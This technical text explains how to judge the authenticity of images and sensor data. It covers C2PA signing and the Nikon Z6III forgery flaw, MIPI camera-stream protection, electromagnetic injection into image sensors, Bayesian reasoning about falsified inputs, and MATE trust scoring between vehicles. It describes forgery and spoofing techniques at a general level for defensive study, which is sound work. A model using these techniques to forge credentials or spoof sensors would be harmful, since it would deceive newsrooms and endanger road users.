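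Publishers can remove assertions, for example to protect a photographer's location, but they must then declare the removal in the claim. Canon, which announced a C2PA service for news organisations in 2026, warns that the recorded capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong. The service also adds a time stamp from an outside authority, but this only shows that the picture existed by that time, so a photographer who set the clock wrongly could still present a picture of last year's flood as one taken today.

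A correctly formed manifest is little use if the device that signed it is easy to misuse. C2PA therefore runs a conformance programme for products that create or check manifests and for the authorities that issue certificates. According to *C2PA conformance program*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, applicants must explain, with diagrams and documentation, how their product generates and stores keys and resists misconfiguration and abuse. This process looks more like FIDO's review of injection defences than a test in which a laboratory attacks the product.

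The C2PA conformance programme has two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed security, according to the certificate company SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach Level 2. Each signing certificate includes the product's level, so checking software can tell whether a picture came from a device with stronger or weaker protection.

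### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and others who need highly trustworthy pictures. By 4 September, a photographer named Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

The weakness was in the multiple exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an earlier picture. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether the earlier picture was authentic before it signed the result. Horshack's first forgery contained a photograph from a second camera with no signing function. The forgery passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He later got the Nikon to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

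The signatures were mathematically correct, and Horshack did not need to extract the secret key to produce them. A protected chip prevents a forger from copying the key, but it signs whatever hash the camera's software gives it. In C2PA's terms, the forged picture had an ingredient of unknown origin, and an accurate manifest would have listed it.

Nikon suspended its Authenticity Service on 5 September, in a notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month it told registered users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between launch and suspension, which meant that genuine photographs as well as forged ones would lose their credentials. The email, reprinted in full in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, warned that the credentials on images already signed were "no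 longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

The withdrawal did not take full effect at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera with a certificate could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate. The available checking tools also did not check for withdrawn certificates by default, and Horshack's forgeries failed only when he turned that check on. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Horshack also showed that other checking sites still accepted the false images.

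Nikon could not fix this alone because it controlled the certificates but not the software readers used to check them. It is unclear whether the service has returned. DOCMA's report on Canon's launch, *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein*, describes Nikon as working on such functions, while Sony and Leica already support C2PA on some cameras.

### Photographs of screens

A camera without Nikon's flaw can still sign a false picture if someone points it at a screen, as with the filmed television described earlier.

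One countermeasure is for the camera to measure depth when it takes the picture and sign the measurements together with the image. This can work because disparity depends on distance, according to the stereo formula given earlier, $D = BF/Z$. Suppose a phone has two lenses 10 millimetres apart, each with a focal length of 3,000 pixels. A burning building 60 metres away has a disparity of 0.5 pixels, but a television showing the fire from half a metre away has a disparity of 60 pixels. Depth can also distinguish a nearby face from a flat picture of one. If a person's ears are 50 centimetres from the phone and the nose is 40, the disparity ranges from 60 to 75 pixels, but on a screen facing the phone it is nearly the same everywhere.

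The depth measurement has to come from the sensors, because software that estimates depth from a single image can make large errors when the image shows a screen, as it did in the experiments with visual illusions. The signature also has to cover the depth data, or a forger could replace them.

Even accurate depth data do not settle every case. They would show that a subject was flat, but someone would still have to decide whether it should have been, because a journalist may have good reasons to photograph a painting, a printed document or a poster. A scene staged with real people and objects has the right depth, so it would pass this check. An attacker could also try to falsify the depth sensor's readings, for example with the false light pulses that mislead LiDAR.

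### Protecting live video in a car

A car's computer may receive 30 frames a second from each camera, so it has much less time to check each image than a reader has to check a photograph. MIPI Alliance (2024), which develops interface specifications for phones and related devices, released a Camera Security Framework to protect such streams on CSI-2, a widely used connection between image sensors and computers.

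The protection runs from the image sensor to the computer that uses the frames. The data may pass through cables and several relay chips on the way. Embedded Computing Design's *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements for Automotive* explains that the protection does not depend on these parts, so a designer can change them without redesigning the security.

The MIPI security framework lets the computer authenticate the sensor, which is meant to expose counterfeit or substandard parts, a risk listed in Flaherty's *MIPI security framework protects image data*. According to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program*, one of the framework's specifications sets common profiles for SPDM, an industry protocol that hardware components can use to authenticate each other and agree on secret keys.

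Once the sensor and computer share a key $k$, the sensor can attach a short tag to its data. In general form, the tag is

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c, F)$$

where $F$ is the frame, $c$ is a counter that rises with each frame, and MAC stands for message authentication code. The computer calculates the tag again from the data it received and rejects the frame if the two differ. This takes much less computing than a public-key signature. But since both ends know the key, either could have made the tag, so it cannot prove to an outsider, such as an accident investigator, that the sensor produced the frame.

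The counter prevents replay. If the last frame the computer accepted had the number 5,000, it rejects any later frame with that number or a lower one. If each journey uses a new key, tags from earlier journeys are also invalid. This would stop an outsider on the car's network from resending old frames as new ones, as in the timing attacks on sensor fusion. It would not expose an attacker who delayed every frame by a tenth of a second, because the frames would still arrive in order with valid tags. Detecting that delay still requires a trustworthy time stamp.

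Checking the tags can cause delay. A camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and 12 bits per pixel produces about 3 billion bits a second at 30 frames a second, and the security hardware has to process all of them. If each frame has only one tag, at the end, the computer cannot verify the first rows until the last ones arrive, up to 33 milliseconds later. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres in that time. A perception network that needs the whole frame would have to wait anyway, but software that starts on the first rows would benefit from a tag on every row, which at 16 bytes per tag would add about 0.3% to the data. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* lists a choice of tag modes and protection levels among the framework's features.

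Keys also complicate repairs. When a garage replaces a broken camera, the car has to accept the new sensor's certificate without accepting a counterfeit. Manufacturers should give each sensor its own key, because anyone who extracted a shared key from one sensor could imitate all the others. A car that is often offline may not receive notice that a certificate has been withdrawn, the same problem that let the Nikon forgeries pass.

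The commands sent to a camera need protection as well. An attacker who could change the exposure setting might make the sensor produce nearly black frames, all with valid tags. MIPI's specification for this control channel appeared only in December 2025, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What’s New in MIPI Security*. Since a new car takes years to develop, few cars now on the road are likely to have the complete framework. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* advertises a ready-made security module for chip designers and claims that it will not become a bottleneck. This is evidence that the module is on the market, but it does not show whether cars use it or how much delay it adds in practice.

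### Interference before the signature

Signatures and tags protect data only from the moment a device computes them. Light, sound or radio waves can corrupt a reading before then. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, studied an older type of sensor that moves electric charge from each pixel along a shared path. Electromagnetic interference can add charge that the sensor cannot distinguish from charge produced by light. In one demonstration, they made a logo appear in an otherwise empty image. A camera that signed this image would produce a valid signature.

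Most cameras now use CMOS sensors, which read out their pixels row by row. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used interference to fill images from such a sensor with bright dots and coloured strips. They collected 90 attacked street images in which at least one of three object detectors missed a person or vehicle, reported one that was not there, or mislabelled one.

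Their detection method uses optically black pixels, which many sensors already have. These pixels lie under an opaque cover, and cameras use them to measure the sensor's output in complete darkness. The pixels' readings should hardly change with the scene. In the tests, the highest reading averaged about 50 without an attack and 680 with one.

If $N(x)$ is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below $x$, and interference raises the readings in $r$ rows by $\delta$, the chance that none of them exceeds the alarm threshold $\theta$ is

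$$P_{\text{miss}} = N(\theta - \delta)^r$$

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker's chance of going undetected falls quickly as they alter more rows. But checking many rows also raises the number of false alarms. If noise pushed only one row in 1,000 over the threshold, and the rows were independent, 86% of unaltered frames with 1,944 rows would trigger an alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of frames, the threshold has to be high enough that noise exceeds it in only about one row in 190,000.

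The best general measure was the spread of the black pixels' readings over a whole frame. Across four sensor models, it had an AUC of 0.980 to 0.996. When the threshold was set to make the rates of missed attacks and false alarms equal, both were between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a small, cheap computer.

For one sensor, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were both 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the probability of missing an attack for 30 frames in a row is about $10^{-47}$. But errors in successive frames are not independent, as with the detectors of altered images, because interference too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% also means about 49 false alarms a minute.

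The evidence comes from laboratory tests with the source of interference very close to the sensor. Most sensors do not let users read their black pixels, so the researchers imitated black pixels by covering ordinary ones. They varied the interference in many ways but did not test an attack meant to disturb the picture without affecting the black pixels. They report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed the method is feasible.

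Whether a signature reveals interference also depends on where the interference enters. In these experiments, it entered through the cable between the sensor and the computer. If the sensor had already computed a tag, as in MIPI's framework, the altered data should fail the check. The car would then detect the attack but would still have lost the frame. A press camera that hashes the finished picture would sign the coloured strips too. Detecting corruption inside the sensor, before any tag exists, still requires a check on the readings themselves.

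### Honest pictures without a signature

Most genuine pictures have no signature to check. Canon's service began with two professional camera models, whose owners have to pay to activate signing. Someone who witnesses a flood will probably film it with a phone that doesn't sign its footage. Even a signed picture loses its record if someone edits it with incompatible software or removes the file's metadata, according to DOCMA.

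A reader who finds no record usually cannot tell which of these things happened. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 honest pictures of the flood, 50 of them signed, and 20 unsigned forgeries. If it rejects every unsigned picture, it excludes all the forgeries but also 950 honest pictures, so about 98% of the pictures it rejects are honest.

C2PA offers a way to recover some lost records. A publisher can store a picture's record, called a manifest, in a searchable database and link it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's visible content. Both can still work after the file loses its metadata. But a fingerprint may match more than one picture, and the original hash will not match a recompressed file. The recovered manifest may include a small copy of the original, which the reader can compare with the picture for signs of editing.

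If a car's manufacturer has fitted protected cameras throughout, every frame should have a tag, so a frame without one indicates a fault or an attack. The car can reject that frame without excluding legitimate sources that have no way to sign their images.

A valid tag is weak evidence about the road itself, because frames that show a projected pedestrian or a sign with a sticker on it have valid tags too.

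## How a source's reliability changes the probability of what it shows

A valid authentication tag on a camera frame can affect how strongly a detection in that frame indicates a pedestrian, although the tag itself does not show that one is there. A detection is evidence of a pedestrian only because the detector fires more often when someone is on the road than when it is empty. An attacker who makes the detector fire on an empty road reduces that difference. Two identical images with identical network scores can therefore support different probabilities of a pedestrian if an attacker is more likely to have falsified one of them.

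### From a detection to a probability

Let $O$ mean that a pedestrian is present and $D$ that the detector fires. Before the detector runs, the probability of a pedestrian is $\pi = 0.02$. With honest input, the detector fires with probability $h = 0.95$ if a pedestrian is present and $f = 0.01$ if not. With probability $s$ an attacker has falsified the input, and the detector then always fires, whether or not anyone is there. This gives

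$$P(D \mid O) = (1-s)h + s, \qquad P(D \mid \text{not } O) = (1-s)f + s$$

and Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of a pedestrian after a detection:

$$P(O \mid D) = \frac{\pi\,[(1-s)h + s]}{\pi\,[(1-s)h + s] + (1-\pi)\,[(1-s)f + s]}$$

With no falsification, the two terms in the denominator are 0.019 and 0.0098, so the probability is 0.66. The table shows how it falls as $s$ rises.

| $s$ | Fires if a pedestrian is present | Fires if the road is empty | Probability of a pedestrian |
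|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20.8% | 0.09 |

The damage depends on how $s$ compares with the detector's own false-alarm rate. If a detector already gives a false alarm for one empty place in 100, a falsification risk of one in 1,000 hardly matters, but a risk of one in 100 doubles its false alarms. A better detector would not help much at $s = 0.2$, because even one that never made a mistake on unfalsified input would give a probability of only 0.093.

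A detection is itself evidence of falsification, so the probabilities for genuine and falsified input, 0.66 and 0.02, should be weighted by each kind's share of detections. Of 1,000 inputs, the 200 falsified ones all make the detector fire, while the 800 genuine ones produce about 23 detections. Nearly 90% of detections therefore come from falsified input, and the correct average is $0.103 \times 0.66 + 0.897 \times 0.02$, or 0.09. Weighting by each kind's share of all inputs, 0.8 and 0.2, would give 0.53, which is far too high.

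An attacker who can hide pedestrians from a detector makes its failure to detect one weaker evidence that none is present. With unaltered input, the probability of a pedestrian falls to 0.1% when the detector reports none. If an attacker prevents detection 20% of the time, that probability is 0.5%.

A source check should change only the part of $s$ that comes from attacks the check can rule out. Suppose the risk of a falsified scene, such as a projected pedestrian, is 0.001 and the risk of replaced data is 0.02. After a detection, the probability that a pedestrian is present is then 0.39. If a valid tag rules out replaced data, the probability rises to 0.64. But on a street where the risk of a falsified scene is 0.2, the same tag raises the probability only from 0.08 to 0.09, because it can't rule out a falsified scene.

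### Why a car might still brake at 0.09

At a probability of 0.09, the road is probably empty, but the car may still need to brake. By the rule derived for projected pedestrians, the threshold for braking depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake unnecessarily. If hitting someone is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%, so the car should brake as long as $s$ is below about 0.39.

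A ratio of 20 is very low for a human life. At the earlier ratio of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the initial 2% would justify braking before the detector had fired. A car with only these two options would stop constantly, which is one reason to include a milder one.

Suppose that slowing down always costs 0.1, on a scale where braking for nothing costs 1 and hitting a pedestrian costs 20, and that it prevents 80% of the expected harm. The expected costs are then:

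| Action | Probability 0.66 | Probability 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Slow down | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Brake hard | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The car should brake hard for the detection from a reliable source and slow down for the one from a doubtful source. Under these costs, braking hard becomes the better choice above a probability of 0.18, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.08.

### Reasoning back to the original input

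In the pedestrian example, every falsification has the same effect. David Ríos Insua and other statisticians in Madrid have developed a more detailed method that models what an attacker would do to each possible input. An early version, *Adversarial classification* (2018), forecasts the attacker's actions to help the classifier choose a label.

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) expresses the difference from an ordinary classifier in two formulas. Let $X$ be the original input and $X'$ the input that arrives after a possible attack. An ordinary classifier that receives $x'$ uses $p(y \mid X = x')$, as if $x'$ were the original. A classifier that allows for an attack uses $p(y \mid X' = x')$. To calculate this, it averages over the originals that could lie behind what it received:

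$$p(y \mid X' = x') = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid x'), \qquad p(x \mid x') \propto p(x' \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common an original $x$ is, and $p(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ arrives as $x'$. The calculation assumes that the attack changes the data but not the true label. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign.

Suppose a car receives an image that looks like a speed limit sign. The prior probability is 0.6 for a speed limit sign and 0.4 for a stop sign, which would look like this only if an attacker had altered it. If attackers alter one stop sign in ten this way, the two explanations have weights of 0.6 and 0.04, so the probability of a stop sign is about 6%. If they alter half, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and the probability is 25%, even though the pixels are the same. The classifier chooses the label with the highest expected utility,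 so at 25% it might treat the sign as a stop sign because running a stop sign is so dangerous.

Estimating $p(x' \mid x)$ is the hard part. Much of the earlier research used game theory and assumed that attacker and defender know each other's aims and costs. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this assumption unrealistic because adversaries in security hide such information. In their alternative, called adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, know and be able to do.

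A spam filter illustrates the problem. When spammers added one word common in legitimate email, the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. The false-alarm rate did not change, because the spammers had no reason to alter legitimate messages. A filter designed for this attack would account for the chance that a message containing such a word is spam with the word added, and for how likely a spammer would be to choose that word.

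Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, answer such questions with a simulation method called approximate Bayesian computation. In outline, the software draws possible originals, simulates an attack on each by an attacker with randomly drawn aims, and keeps the originals whose attacked versions resemble the input it received. They also propose a version for large problems that runs these simulations during training.

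### A test on handwritten digits

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested both approaches on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which uses many plausible sets of weights instead of one. To average over possible original images, they used the training images and weighted each by the probability that an attack would turn it into the image received. An "offline" version gave every set of weights equal influence, and an "online" version gave more influence to those that better explained the input.

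Each defence applied during training assumed a different attacker. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits and under a 50-step PGD attack. The one-step attacks are much weaker versions of PGD.

| Defence | Unaltered digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Averaging over originals, online | 89% | 81% |
| Averaging over originals, offline | 87% | 77% |
| Training on a fixed one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
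| Training on a one-step attack with random noise | 96% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training on attacks from a second neural network | 96% | 60% |

The training defences all faced the same attack, but their accuracy under it ranged from 14% to 70%, depending largely on the attacker each defence assumed. The 14% probably understates what ordinary adversarial training can do, because the standard method trains on multi-step attacks. How common the defender assumes attacks to be also matters. The 96% and 60% in the last row come from training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. When Arce and colleagues trained the same defence only on attacked images, its accuracy fell to 59% on clean digits and 47% under attack.

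Averaging gave the highest accuracy under this attack, but its probabilities were poor. Arce and colleagues measured them by the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave the true digit. On unaltered images, the undefended network scored 0.12, or a typical $p$ of 0.89. Online averaging scored 3.46, or a typical $p$ of 0.03, and the offline version did much worse. Since online averaging still labelled 89% of the digits correctly, it must have given the true digit almost no probability in many of the others. Under attack, online averaging scored 4.10, compared with 16.33 for the undefended network.

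This matters because the method is meant to produce better probabilities. Its formula is correct if its parts are, but this version treated only the training images as possible originals, and Arce and colleagues call it oversimplified. It also has to store the whole training set and calculate the probability of each attack, which is feasible for small images of digits but much harder for street scenes.

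None of these defences used information about where an image came from, but $p(x' \mid x)$ could be made to depend on it. In the example of the altered stop signs, a record of tampering on one street might justify using the higher attack rate there and keeping the lower one for other streets.

### Trust in an observation

"Confidence" can mean the probability of a claim or the trust a system places in a report of it. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) separates the two, defining a learner's confidence as how seriously to take an observation when updating beliefs. It ranges from no confidence, which leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged, to full confidence, which means adopting the observation completely. If an untrusted source reports something the learner already believes, the learner has low confidence in the report but still gives the claim a high probability.

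In his simplest example, a learner with beliefs $P$ observes $\phi$ with confidence $\alpha$ and moves part of the way towards the beliefs that full trust would justify:

$$P_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\,(P \mid \phi)$$

The pedestrian example has this form. The initial probability is 0.02, and a fully trusted detection would raise it to 0.66. At $s = 0.2$, the correct $\alpha$ is 0.103, not 0.8, which is the probability before the detection that the source was honest.

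Richardson also distinguishes trust from statistical reliability, meaning how accurate a source has been or how noisy its measurements are. The Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements over time, connects the two. If the current estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and a new measurement has noise variance $r^2$, the filter moves the estimate towards the measurement by the fraction

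$$K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + r^2}$$

Suppose a car estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a variance of 4, and a sensor reports 23 metres. If the sensor's noise variance is 1, then $K$ is 0.8 and the new estimate is 22.4 metres. If the noise variance is 16, $K$ is 0.2 and the estimate is 20.6.

The formula for $K$ is optimal only if the sensor's error is independent noise. An attacker's error is deliberate, and he can have taken over a sensor with an excellent record. Past accuracy should influence trust, but Richardson argues that trust can also depend on other things. His theory describes what a trust value does but leaves open how much confidence a learner should place in an observation.

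Under his rule for combining observations, two independent observations with confidences $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have a combined confidence of $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_1\alpha_2$. Applying this rule to video can overstate the probability of what it shows, because the frames may not be independent. If a car treated 30 frames from a doubtful camera as independent, each with a confidence of 0.103, their combined confidence after one second would be 0.96, and the probability of a pedestrian would rise to 0.64. But an attacker who replaces the feed falsifies every frame together. If $s$ is 0.2 for the whole feed, no number of frames can raise the probability above 0.093, because all of them could come from the same attack.

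### Three places for source evidence

A designer can include source evidence in the confidence score. This is the natural choice when the receiving software needs a single probability, as in the braking calculation, and the designer can estimate $s$ reasonably well. It also corrects the calibration failure described earlier, in which 200 false objects arrived over one data link. But it helps only if later software uses the score properly. A planner that treats every score above 0.05 alike, for example, would gain nothing from a more accurate one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about uncertainty estimates in general, which help only if something downstream acts on them.

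A fusion system can instead give each source a weight. This works well when the sources measure the same quantity and differ mainly in how noisy they are, as in the Kalman filter. It lets a car make some use of a poor sensor instead of discarding it. MATE, a system for sharing detections between vehicles, weights reports from other cars in this way. But weighting handles badly falsified data poorly. If an accurate camera places a pedestrian at 20 metres and a spoofed LiDAR places the same pedestrian at 60, equal weights give 40 metres, where there is nobody. Reducing the LiDAR's weight to 0.2 still gives 28 metres. When two reports are too far apart for noise to explain, the system should treat them as competing explanations instead of averaging them.

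A system can also leave source evidence out of the probability estimate and use it to reject data or attach a warning. Rejection works best when genuine data almost always passes the check and a failure almost certainly means tampering or a fault, as with frames from a car's own protected camera. A warning is better when a failed check calls for a different action, not just less confidence. For example, a bank that suspects a virtual camera may ask for a video from another device.

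A system can adjust for a sensor's reliability in more than one way, but it should not count the same evidence twice. If the score for a detection already allows for a 20% risk of falsification, reducing the sensor's weight for the same reason will make the final probability too low.

### Stated confidence in vision-language models

A designer could try to account for a source's reliability just by describing the source in a vision-language model's prompt and asking the model how confident it is. This would work only if the model's stated confidence responded properly to the description. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it would. They used mathematical questions with images to test whether a model's stated confidence depends on its own written reasoning.

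In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a substantially different one and left the rest unchanged. Confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.1 in about 40% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available model, and in 82 to 90% for a version trained for better calibration. In another experiment, confidence fell modestly as the researchers hid up to three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it.

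The models' reasoning also included expressions of doubt, such as "let me recheck". After these expressions, the first model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither model's confidence fell consistently. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary calibration measures cannot detect this problem, because a model can score well by learning how often it is right on each kind of question.

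These experiments are only indirect evidence because they changed the model's reasoning rather than the information it was given about an image's origin. A direct test would give a model the same images with different descriptions of their source. When the source is doubtful, the model should be less confident that a building is burning but about as confident that the picture shows a fire. Until a particular model passes this test, calculating the effect of the source outside the model is safer.

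### How well the risk has to be known

Nobody has good statistics on how often attackers falsify road scenes or camera feeds, and past rates may not predict what a new attacker will do. If $s$ is little more than a guess, a probability calculated from it may look more precise than it is.

But a decision often needs only a rough value of $s$. With the three actions above, the car should brake hard if $s$ is below about 0.08 and slow down if it is higher, so an engineer who believes $s$ is between 0.0001 and 0.01 does not need a more precise estimate. For a single detection, only the average of $s$ matters, because both terms in the formula are linear in $s$. If $s$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the answer is the same as for 0.2.

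A calculation that leaves out the source still has this problem, because it assumes that $s$ is zero or the same for every source. The objection is stronger near a threshold. If plausible estimates of $s$ lie on both sides of 0.08, the system should choose an action that is acceptable in either case or collect evidence from another source.

### Attackers who seek out trusted sources

If a system gives more weight to signed cameras, attackers have more reason to compromise them. The Nikon forgeries illustrate how valuable a trusted source can be. If engineers assign a signed camera a risk of 0.001 and attackers raise the actual risk to 0.02, the car will still calculate a probability of 0.64 after a detection, when the correct value is 0.39.

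The value of $s$ must therefore account for how attackers react to the trust policy. Adversarial risk analysis is designed for this, since it models an attacker who chooses the most rewarding option. Trusted sources may still be less risky than the rest, because extracting a key from a protected chip may be far harder than sending false data over an open link. But the system should never set $s$ to zero, and it needs a way to withdraw trust quickly when someone finds a weakness.

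### Honest data without a signature

A missing signature should count against an image only to the extent that honest images usually have one. In the earlier example of the flood, a newspaper received 1,000 honest pictures, 50 of them signed, and 20 unsigned forgeries. The chance that a picture is forged is 2.0% before anyone checks for a signature, and 2.1% among the 970 unsigned pictures. The missing signature is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and a newspaper that greatly reduced its confidence in unsigned pictures would be miscalculating and treating the people who sent them unfairly.

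A missing signature becomes stronger evidence of forgery as more honest pictures are signed. If 990 of the 1,000 honest pictures were signed, the unsigned pictures would be ten honest ones and 20 forgeries, so two-thirds would be false. A witness with an old phone would then look suspicious, although neither the witness nor the phone had changed. This is unfair even if the probability is correct, because it describes unsigned pictures as a group, not any one witness. When a signature is missing, the newspaper can reduce the harm by looking for other evidence, such as a second witness, instead of rejecting the picture.

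### What a single number hides

A probability of 0.09 can have different causes. At $s = 0.2$, it comes from a good detector whose input an attacker has probably falsified. In thick fog, a detector that fires for 46% of pedestrians and 10% of empty places gives the same 0.09 with unaltered input. More frames from the same camera may resolve the uncertainty in fog as the car gets closer, but they are nearly useless if an attacker controls the feed, and the car then needs another sensor.

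A system can avoid this loss of information by storing two probabilities separately until it has to act. For the doubtful source, it would store the probability of a pedestrian if the input is genuine (0.66) and the probability that the input is false, given the detection (0.90). In the fog, the values would be 0.09 and 0. The planner can calculate the merged probability from either pair, using the weighted average given earlier, but it cannot recover the pair from the merged probability. PaTAS, a method for neural networks, similarly keeps an estimate of trust alongside the network's ordinary output. Separate values also help an engineer investigate an accident, because 0.09 alone would not show whether to repair the camera or its data link.

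## Weighting each vehicle's reports by trust

The calculation in the previous section needed a value for $s$, the risk that a source's data is false, and nobody has good statistics for it. But when several machines watch the same street, a system can estimate how reliable each one is by comparing their reports. MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator, does this for networks of vehicles and roadside sensors. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) tests it in a simulated city.

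### Valid keys, false reports

In such a network, each car or roadside sensor, called an agent, sends a central computer its position, an estimate of the area it can see, and a list of the objects it is tracking. The central computer, called the aggregator, converts the lists to common coordinates, matches reports of the same object, and merges them into one picture of the intersection.

Digital signatures stop outsiders from adding reports, but a hacked car still has its signing keys. Hallyburton and Pajic assume an insider of this kind, who can add, remove or shift reported objects and make a false object move plausibly from frame to frame.

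Signatures are still necessary because the aggregator has to know which agent sent a report before it can keep a record of that agent's reliability. Without them, an attacker could pose as 20 agents and outvote the honest ones. MATE therefore assumes that each agent's identity is known and estimates its reliability from the content of its reports.

Hallyburton and Pajic define trust as the degree to which information agrees with physical laws and the true state of the environment. This definition covers both accidental errors and deliberate falsification, so a car with a dirty sensor and a car that sends falsified data can get the same low score.

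### How a report changes trust

MATE keeps a Beta distribution for every agent and another for every tracked object. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, in this case the trust $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) \propto \tau^{\alpha-1}(1-\tau)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Favourable evidence raises $\alpha$ and unfavourable evidence raises $\beta$. Beta(1,1) is flat, with a mean of 0.5, and suits an agent the system knows nothing about. Beta(50,50) has the same mean but is much narrower, and describes an agent with a long, evenly mixed record.

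Before each update, MATE carries the old estimates forward in time, so that trust can change if someone takes over an agent midway. One simple rule for this drift moves both parameters back towards their starting values, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\alpha + \rho\,\alpha_0, \qquad \beta \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\beta + \rho\,\beta_0$$

Suppose an agent starts at Beta(1,1), each frame adds one unit of evidence, and $\rho$ is 0.05. However long the agent has been honest, its record never adds more than 20 to $\alpha$. If it then lies in every frame, its mean trust falls below 0.5 after 14 frames. Without drift, an agent with 100 past agreements would have to lie 101 times before its mean trust fell below 0.5.

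MATE then compares what each agent reported with what it should have seen. No sensor measures trust directly, so Hallyburton and Pajic call the results pseudomeasurements. Each has a value $v$, which is near 1 if the agent's report supports the object and near 0 if it contradicts it, and a confidence $c$, which determines how much the comparison counts. Adding up over all agents $k$ gives the change in trust for object $j$:

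$$\Delta\alpha_j = \sum_k c_{jk}\,v_{jk}, \qquad \Delta\beta_j = \sum_k c_{jk}\,(1-v_{jk})$$

The calculation needs only these sums, because a Beta distribution updated with yes-or-no evidence is still a Beta distribution. The designer can also multiply the terms in $\Delta\beta$ by a weight greater than one when $v$ is low, so that trust in an agent falls faster than it rises.

Suppose an object starts at Beta(1,1). An agent with trust 0.9 reports it, and two agents with trust 0.8 should see it but do not. If $c$ is each agent's trust, then $\Delta\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\Delta\beta$ is 1.6. The table also gives the result when negative evidence counts three times, and when a parked van blocks the view of both silent agents.

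| Case | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Mean trust in the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| Negative evidence counts three times | 1.9 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| View of both silent agents blocked | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

MATE then uses the object's new trust value to update its trust in the agents. Because the object's value is 0.42, the agent that reported it receives a mildly unfavourable value, and the two that did not report it receive mildly favourable ones. MATE alternates between the two calculations because updating objects and agents together would be much harder. Hallyburton and Pajic borrowed the idea from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that also handles one group of unknowns at a time.

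The mean of 0.42 is closer to a weighted share of votes than to a probability that the object exists. If the same three agents repeated the same answers for ten frames with unchanged trust and no drift, the mean would fall only to 0.37 and could never go below 0.36. This avoids the mistake of treating 30 frames from one camera as 30 independent observations. But the distribution gets narrower with every frame, so the system assigns increasing confidence to a number that only reflects how the agents are divided.

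### Why the field of view matters

The last row of the table shows how important it is to know what each agent can see. An agent's failure to report an object is evidence against the object only if nothing, such as a van, is blocking the agent's view. Many earlier systems gave every sensor a fixed field of view, such as a circle. At a busy intersection, this would constantly penalise cars that send genuine data, because traffic often blocks their view.

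MATE estimates each agent's visible area from its LiDAR data in every frame. It traces the beams from the sensor to where they stopped and treats the ground beyond as hidden. If the estimate is too large, honest agents lose trust for missing objects they could not have seen, and if it is too small, an attacker can leave objects out without losing trust.

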